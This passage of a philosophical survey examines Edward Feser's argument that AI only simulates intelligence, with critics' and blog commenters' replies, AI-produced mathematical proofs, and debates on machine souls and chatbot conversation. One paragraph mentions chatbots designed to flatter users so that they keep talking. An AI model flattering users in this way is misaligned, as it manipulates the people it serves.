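Feser's most direct answer to the appeal to evidence is that the dispute is not about evidence. The *Nature* article uses inference to the best explanation, treating "AI is intelligent" and "AI simulates intelligence" as rival explanations of the same facts, to be compared for simplicity and fit. Feser calls this reasoning silly here, as it would be silly to treat "Penn and Teller are not really doing magic" as a hypothesis. He thinks the methods used settle the question in both cases.

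The philosopher Tim Maudlin also rejects the article's conclusion, but he uses the inference that Feser dismisses. In his comments at Daily Nous, Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible question. It would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in good output. We do infer intelligence from what other people say, but we also know that they are people, with brains like ours. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that fruit was grown. If we learned that many people were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin says that how an AI came about is likewise part of the evidence, and that at present the inference to intelligence fails.

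This seems the better way to be a sceptic. It explains why a machine's origin matters without assuming that its origin settles the question. Because it relies on evidence, its conclusion is also open to revision. The look-up table shows that intelligence is not *defined* by output, but a table can only return what somebody has put into it, so it is a poor explanation of an answer that nobody had before.

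Feser does not keep to his own rule, either. He says in 2026 that programs can often be "tripped up", and that these failures reveal a lack of understanding. In his 2019 City Journal review he is blunter, and treats the glitches as proof that software does not perceive things as people do. In both cases he is drawing an inference from behavior. If mistakes are evidence that a program doesn't understand, their absence should be at least some evidence that it does. Feser accepts the first inference but not the second, since he says in both places that fixing the mistakes would change nothing.

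### Is there anything a computer will never do?

One commenter on the 2026 post asked for a plain answer on whether there is any specific behavior that Feser would say computers will never exhibit because it requires intelligence, which computers can't have.

Another reader replied that behavior is irrelevant because Feser's point concerns the nature of the thing that behaves. The commenter said that he understood the distinction but still wanted an answer. If the argument has no consequences for what computers will do, he wrote, "let's state that directly and explicitly", since many people will assume that it does. Feser had not replied in the thread by April 2026. He had encountered the question before, in an exchange at The New Atlantis, where someone asked how far he and the writer Ari Schulman thought machines might get at *mimicking* intelligence, leaving consciousness aside.

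The argument from how computers work doesn't supply an X. Feser allows that more data and better algorithms will make the simulation more convincing, and he gives no point at which the improvement must stop. To find one, he would need an argument that even the outward results of some part of thinking can't be computed. Rapaport says that no such argument has won general acceptance. A third commenter suggested that a Thomist need not look for one, because computers are very well-designed products of real intelligence and so may be able to reproduce any intelligent behavior.

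In 2019, however, Feser did name a specific task that he thought computers couldn't do. He says a computer "cannot distinguish bogus correlations from significant ones" because it lacks concepts, so it can't dismiss the link between an Australian town's temperatures and American stock prices as a person would.

This has the form that the commenter asked for, and it is false of current chatbots. A chatbot asked about the Australian town will answer that the correlation is probably a coincidence and explain why. Either the chatbot has the relevant concepts or the task does not require them. Feser would say that the task does not require them, but then his review was wrong to infer what a computer can't do from the concepts it lacks.

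### The proofs of 2026

Another reader of the February post, who also disagreed with the *Nature* article, had the impression that Feser expected a simulation of intelligence to fall short somewhere in its behavior. The reader named some things that would prove this expectation wrong, including computers that "make revolutionary mathematical and scientific discoveries without any human aid".

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, though mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

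A larger result followed on October 6, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point must get one of a fixed number of colors, and every link has a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. It holds that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some coloring satisfies nearly all the rules from networks where no coloring satisfies more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means that no fast method can do this in general unless a huge class of other hard problems is easy too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, as a result, doing even slightly better than one of the field's main approximation techniques is NP-hard for many optimization problems.

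The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages Aaronson posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained that the paper was horribly written and its citations were often irrelevant. She also said that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction.

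By late November this had become almost routine. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson calls that problem a "warmup" for the question of whether P equals NP.

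The "stochastic parrots" in Aaronson's title are a joke about an old objection to language models, which Johnson puts as the claim that they only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. These proofs refute the claim that they must fail. They also refute Feser's 2019 claim that machines will always be "infinitely dumber", if he meant it as a claim about performance. At least in mathematics, they reach the third level described in *Nature*, within a year of an article that had treated that level as more than anyone should ask. A strict reader could say that the machines had human aid, because people chose the problems and built the systems, but human mathematicians also work on problems that other people pose.

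Some of Feser's commenters said that language models "can't even add", and one reported a recent failure with the chatbot's "maths option" switched on. A proof in complexity theory doesn't test addition, and chatbots may well still get sums wrong, but so do mathematicians, and such errors no longer seem a good reason to think that chatbots can't do mathematics. Feser's quaddition argument uses a strict sense of "add" in which no machine adds, not even a pocket calculator, but that argument is not about getting sums wrong. The proof also doesn't refute Feser's own remark that programs can often be tripped up, because he did not say that they always can. Moshkovitz's complaint about the citations gives that remark some support.

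The proof doesn't affect Feser's main claim. If a machine that responds only to the physical properties of symbols can't understand anything, then it didn't understand the Unique Games Conjecture when it proved it. Checking the proof in Lean isn't evidence against him, since Lean applies fixed rules and doesn't need to understand the proof either. A reader defending Feser in the comments had already pointed out that a music box produces real music without being a musician. By the same reasoning, the proof is real whether or not the machine is a mathematician, which remains in dispute.

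In September, Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) attacked the "neverending shell game" of sceptics who promise to reconsider once AI does some particular thing, and then name a new thing when it does. This isn't a fair description of Feser's central argument, which never named anything AI would have to do, though it is closer to fair for the 2019 review.

The proofs make one of Feser's claims harder to state. In the review he places the intelligence in a computer's designers and users, "not in the machine". This is easy to accept for a slide rule. But according to Aaronson, when OpenAI released its results, it appeared that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. People had supplied the definitions, the axioms and the conjecture, so Feser can still say that every symbol in the proof got its meaning from us, but he can't say that the *argument* was in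 the designers or the users, because none of them had thought of it.

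## Reader debates and reception

Readers left 56 comments on Feser's 2023 post about substances and artifacts and 90 on his 2026 post about AI, the two posts that contain most of his case. None of the comments is recognizably his. In both threads, readers asked him to answer a particular objection, but only other readers answered, so he might not accept their defenses.

Three disputes among commenters on Feser's blog are worth following because they test parts of his case that he passes over quickly in his posts. Commenters on a Thomist's blog are self-selected, so the number who agreed with him is not evidence of what philosophers in general think.

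### The rock and the rabbit

A persistent critic called StardustyPsyche opened the 2023 thread by attacking the distinction between substances and artifacts. He imagines hammering a big rock down to the size of his palm and throwing it at a rabbit, then throwing a nearly identical rock shaped by natural forces. On Feser's account, he says, only the second rock has powers beyond those of its parts, yet both do the same thing to the rabbit. Archaeologists sometimes struggle to tell stone tools from naturally broken stones, which would be odd if only the natural stones had such powers.

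One reader replied that both rocks become artifacts when somebody throws them, since killing rabbits is not part of a rock's nature. The critic answered that picking up a rock would then change what it is. A better reply, made later, was that a stone remains a substance whatever its shape and however it got that shape. The weapon is the stone together with the hand that throws it, and only the weapon is an artifact. On this view the two rocks do not differ in kind, which seems right.

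The critic also asked whether a beaver's dam is natural or artificial, since Feser's post allows that a beaver can build a real dam and a beaver is as natural as the river. Nobody answered. A Thomist could say that the dam's purpose is external to the sticks even though a natural animal supplies it. The distinction would then be between ends that a thing has of its own and ends that something else gives it, not between nature and human work.

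A reader named Vincent argued similarly that some parts never come together by themselves but, once someone has combined them, naturally tend to stay together and work as a unit. Other readers gave examples, such as manufactured diamonds and water that a chemist makes from hydrogen and oxygen. One recalled Feser saying that even Styrofoam is arguably a substance. Another commenter warned that moving things next to each other isn't enough to make them one thing, since two pieces of gravel stay two pieces until heat and pressure turn them into one rock.

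To show that a computer is an artifact, Feser has to show that its parts never become a new substance, not just that people built it. By his standards that looks easy for present machines, since the copper in a server is still copper. But *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, an essay in The European Conservative that also works from Aquinas, argues that this may not always be so. It borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Rota: bakers make bread, yet Aquinas held that a loaf has a substantial form, because natural processes in the ingredients produce it under human guidance. An AI system produced in that way, perhaps an organic or quantum computer, could be a substance too. The essay doesn't conclude that such a machine would have concepts, since it might only recognize things the way a sheep recognizes a wolf.

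Feser's readers couldn't agree on what counts as a substance even in cases much simpler than a machine. One was inclined to call steam an aggregate of molecules but liquid water and ice substances. Another noted that a lump of gold bends, melts and shines, while a single gold atom does none of these things, which suggests that the lump is the substance. But cutting the lump in half gives two lumps of gold, and he admitted that he had no solution. These puzzles make it harder to be sure whether a machine that works very differently from today's would be a substance. They don't make the hammock a hard case, and a Thomist will think that a rack of servers is like the hammock.

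### Could God give a machine a soul?

Thomists believe that God creates each human soul directly, while the parents provide the matter. In the 2026 thread, a reader called Mr. Green asked why the matter has to come from parents. He wrote that people already produce new intelligences every day by arranging matter in the right way, so God could presumably give a soul to a sufficiently sophisticated robot. He asked how sure we could then be that dismantling such a robot wasn't killing something. Another sympathetic reader agreed that nobody can rule this out dogmatically, although he considered current language models little more than word-association machines.

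Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said something similar about the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022. *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers* (Lazzari 2024) quotes him as asking, "Who am I to tell god where souls can be put?" Google fired him for breaking confidentiality rules.

Other readers rejected the idea, saying that a robot is an artifact and that no mechanical process, however complex, produces an intellect. A commenter named Tony made this argument most carefully, saying that the chips in a computer are a collection that people hold together for their own purposes. If God turned them into a single being with a rational soul, he would have replaced the computer with a new being. That being might use the chips in something like the old way, but it wouldn't be a computer that had acquired a soul.

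The two sides are closer than they sound, because Mr. Green had also said that computers that became intelligent "wouldn't be computers any more". They disagree mostly about how much the possibility matters, and it matters quite a lot for what Feser says we *know*. Tony added that looking for a physical difference between the old collection and the new being would be a mistake, like a surgeon looking for the soul. But if the change needn't make a physical difference, studying the circuits can't establish that God hasn't made such a being, and one would also have to assume that he hasn't. This assumption is sensible, and believers already make it about other machines, such as toasters, but it isn't the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" that Feser describes.

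One reader argued that because we couldn't know whether a sufficiently advanced AI had a soul, we would have to treat it as though it did, and that it would be gravely wrong to build one. As it stands, this argument would also apply to a toaster, since we can't inspect a toaster for a soul either. The reader evidently thinks that advanced behavior makes a soul more likely, but that would mean behavior is evidence of a soul after all.

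Another commenter asked whether a monkey would suddenly acquire a rational soul if scientists made its brain as complex as ours. The only reply was that a monkey, unlike a robot, is already a natural substance. That is true, but it makes the question more difficult for a Thomist, who can't answer that the monkey is an artifact.

### Is it wrong to talk to a chatbot?

One reader of the 2026 post wanted Feser's opinion of *AI Chatbots Are Evil*, an article in the Catholic magazine New Polity by Marc Barnes, one of its editors. Barnes assumes what Feser concludes, that chatbots have no intelligence, and argues that conversing with them is therefore wrong in itself.

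Philosophers call this a perverted faculty argument, a kind that Feser has written about before. Such arguments hold that it is wrong to use a human power in a way that deliberately frustrates its natural end. Eating is for nourishment, so a person who vomits up every meal to stay thin frustrates that end. Barnes says conversation is for communion with another intelligence. A couple in love can talk all night about nothing and enjoy it, because each is getting to know the other. Someone who converses with a chatbot becomes open and vulnerable to a thing that can't be open in return. Barnes thinks we already sense this about AI girlfriends, and that the problem would remain if the conversation were about Sophocles.

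He also says that remembering the chatbot is only a program does not help, because conversing with it already treats it as intelligent. He allows people to give it commands or use it as a search engine, much as one says "come over here" to a dog. But he thinks this, like using a nuclear bomb as a stage prop, may be permissible but is rather stupid, and that the user will be tempted to "just talk to it".

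A reader of Feser's post objected that typing to a chatbot is no different in kind from clicking "OK" or using a calculator, and that if Barnes were right, a "Pull" sign on a door would be suspect too. Another reader, René López, answered on Barnes's behalf that nobody mistakes a button for a conversation partner. But López also had doubts about the argument. He reasoned that if real conversation takes two intelligences, nobody ever converses with a chatbot, so it's unclear which act the chatbot frustrates. He also wondered whether the argument would forbid using sign language with apes. A third commenter thought not, since people don't expect an ape to reply as a person would. López pointed out that Barnes can't use this defense, because Barnes says the speaker's beliefs make no difference.

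*New Polity* also published the opposing view. Joseph Hobbs, who works for the software company Databricks, argued against Barnes in *Debate*, on its podcast. *In Defense of AI Chatbots* then made a similar case in writing, also in *New Polity*. It says that designers have various purposes, and that many give a program a human manner only to make information easier to find. It gives the example of the voice in a GPS device, which speaks in the first person but which nobody takes for a person. It accepts that some people will be tempted to treat chatbots as friends and should stay away from them, just as some people should avoid alcohol, but says this would justify prudence, not a general prohibition.

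That is a good answer to the warning about temptation, but it doesn't settle whether conversing with a machine is wrong in itself. Someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe, say that the oven is broken, and ask for another. If this is only a series of commands, Barnes permits it, and most ordinary use of chatbots is innocent. If it is a conversation, people can converse without seeking communion with anyone, and his account of what conversation is for looks too narrow. Frustrating an act is also different from merely not completing it. Few people would put chewing gum in the same class as bulimia, even though gum doesn't nourish anyone.

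Barnes's argument is stronger when applied to chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking. Mars Hill Audio's *The destructive perils of speech without a real partner* connects his essay with the philosopher Josef Pieper, who held that speech without a true partner becomes a means of manipulation. Pieper's view is a reason to blame the companies that design such chatbots more than the people who use them.

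### The posts outside the blog

Feser's posts have circulated mainly among people likely to agree with him. In a 2019 article for Mind Matters, Michael Egnor wrote that "Feser is right" and that there is "not a shred of intelligence in a computer". Egnor is a professor of neurosurgery who later co-wrote a book arguing that the soul exists. By September 2019, Mind Matters had also interviewed Feser on its podcast, and its contributors included Gary Smith, whose book Feser had reviewed.

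Egnor also compares believing that a computer is intelligent to believing that a voice on the telephone comes from a mind inside the telephone. But the speaker at the other end of a telephone call knows what the message is, whereas nobody behind OpenAI's model had thought of the proof when it proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

Catholic World Report, where Feser is a regular writer with 61 listed articles, republished his 2026 post in slightly different form. Il Cattolico, an Italian Catholic site, then linked to the article in its press review. This shows that the post reached readers, but not that philosophers accept its argument.

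Even Catholic World Report's ten comments included dissent. The first accused Feser of the same question-begging he found in *Nature*, saying he gives no evidence that AI merely simulates intelligence and that people can be "tripped up" too. A former chip designer replied that a computer can no more think than a light bulb can contemplate the painting it lights, and that no computer would sacrifice itself for love. Another reader objected that love is irrelevant to the question, which is what problems AI can solve. Someone else argued that computers are deterministic, so a chatbot given the same input would always give the same output unless it had a source of random numbers. Feser's argument doesn't depend on love or determinism. In his view, even a machine that used random numbers would respond only to the physical properties of symbols.

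No published academic reply to Feser's posts has turned up, nor any response from Chen, Belkin and colleagues, whose *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) he criticized. Scholars seldom answer blog posts in journals, so the lack of a reply doesn't show what they think of his argument. The Daily Nous discussion of the article doesn't mention him, but it began before he posted.

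In a separate discussion, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter raised an objection that resembles Feser's view of artifacts but does not rely on Aristotle. The commenter argued that something must be a distinct thing before it can be intelligent, and asked whether the thing in this case is GPT-5, one user's conversation with it, or all the electrical activity in the data center. On the commenter's view, people draw these lines, much as they make strips of green paper into dollar bills, whereas Immanuel Kant and Karl Marx were two different beings whatever anyone said. Another participant joked that he had indeed been assuming that LLMs exist, unlike in 1926. But the objection was that people decide where one LLM stops and another starts, which could be true even though LLMs exist.

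### Lazzari's more cautious Thomism

Edmund Lazzari, a theologian at Duquesne University, reached a weaker conclusion than Feser's from much the same tradition. His article in the journal *New Blackfriars* doesn't discuss Feser. Lazzari begins by building a Thomist argument *for* chatbot souls. To predicate is to attribute a general quality to a particular thing, as in "the book is blue", and some recent Thomists treat this as the clearest sign of an immaterial intellect. The argument then runs:

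1. Anything that predicates in syntactical language knows universals, such as what it is to be blue.
2. Anything that knows universals has an immaterial power of knowing.
3. Chatbots predicate in syntactical language.
4. Therefore chatbots have an immaterial power of knowing.

The philosopher Gyula Klima's quick reply, which is close to Feser's, is that computers process information in matter and so can't grasp universals. Lazzari shows that a defender of chatbot souls could answer that people also speak by means of a material brain, so he attacks the first and third premises instead.

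Lazzari uses an example from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Suppose a model is trained on a large amount of English text and many unlabeled photographs, with nothing connecting the text to the photographs. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model would have no way to find the right picture. Text alone gives it the form of language, but not the link between words and what people use them to communicate. Lazzari finds a similar requirement in Aquinas, who held that the intellect gets the concept of a dog by abstracting it from actual dogs. In Lazzari's view, fluent sentences without that link aren't real predication. He applies the same standard to people and suspects that some undergraduate papers fail it.

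Lazzari concludes only that the language of current chatbots is not evidence that they have immaterial souls, whereas Feser's conclusion also covers future programs. Lazzari also grants that his approach may be limited in recognizing what abstraction would look like in a non-human intelligence.

New technology can also weaken the more cautious argument more easily. Lazzari wrote in 2023 about systems that he took to have no source of information outside language. Developers now train models on pictures together with text, and such a model can detect whether the dog in a photograph is jumping. Lazzari has another argument that would apply to pictures as well as words. He considers whether programmers might put knowledge into a chatbot as God puts it directly into angels, and replies that the program only calculates how parts of its data go together, without ever grasping a whole. But this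 argument brings him back to Feser's position, and he would then also need to explain why a process made up of such calculations can't amount to understanding.
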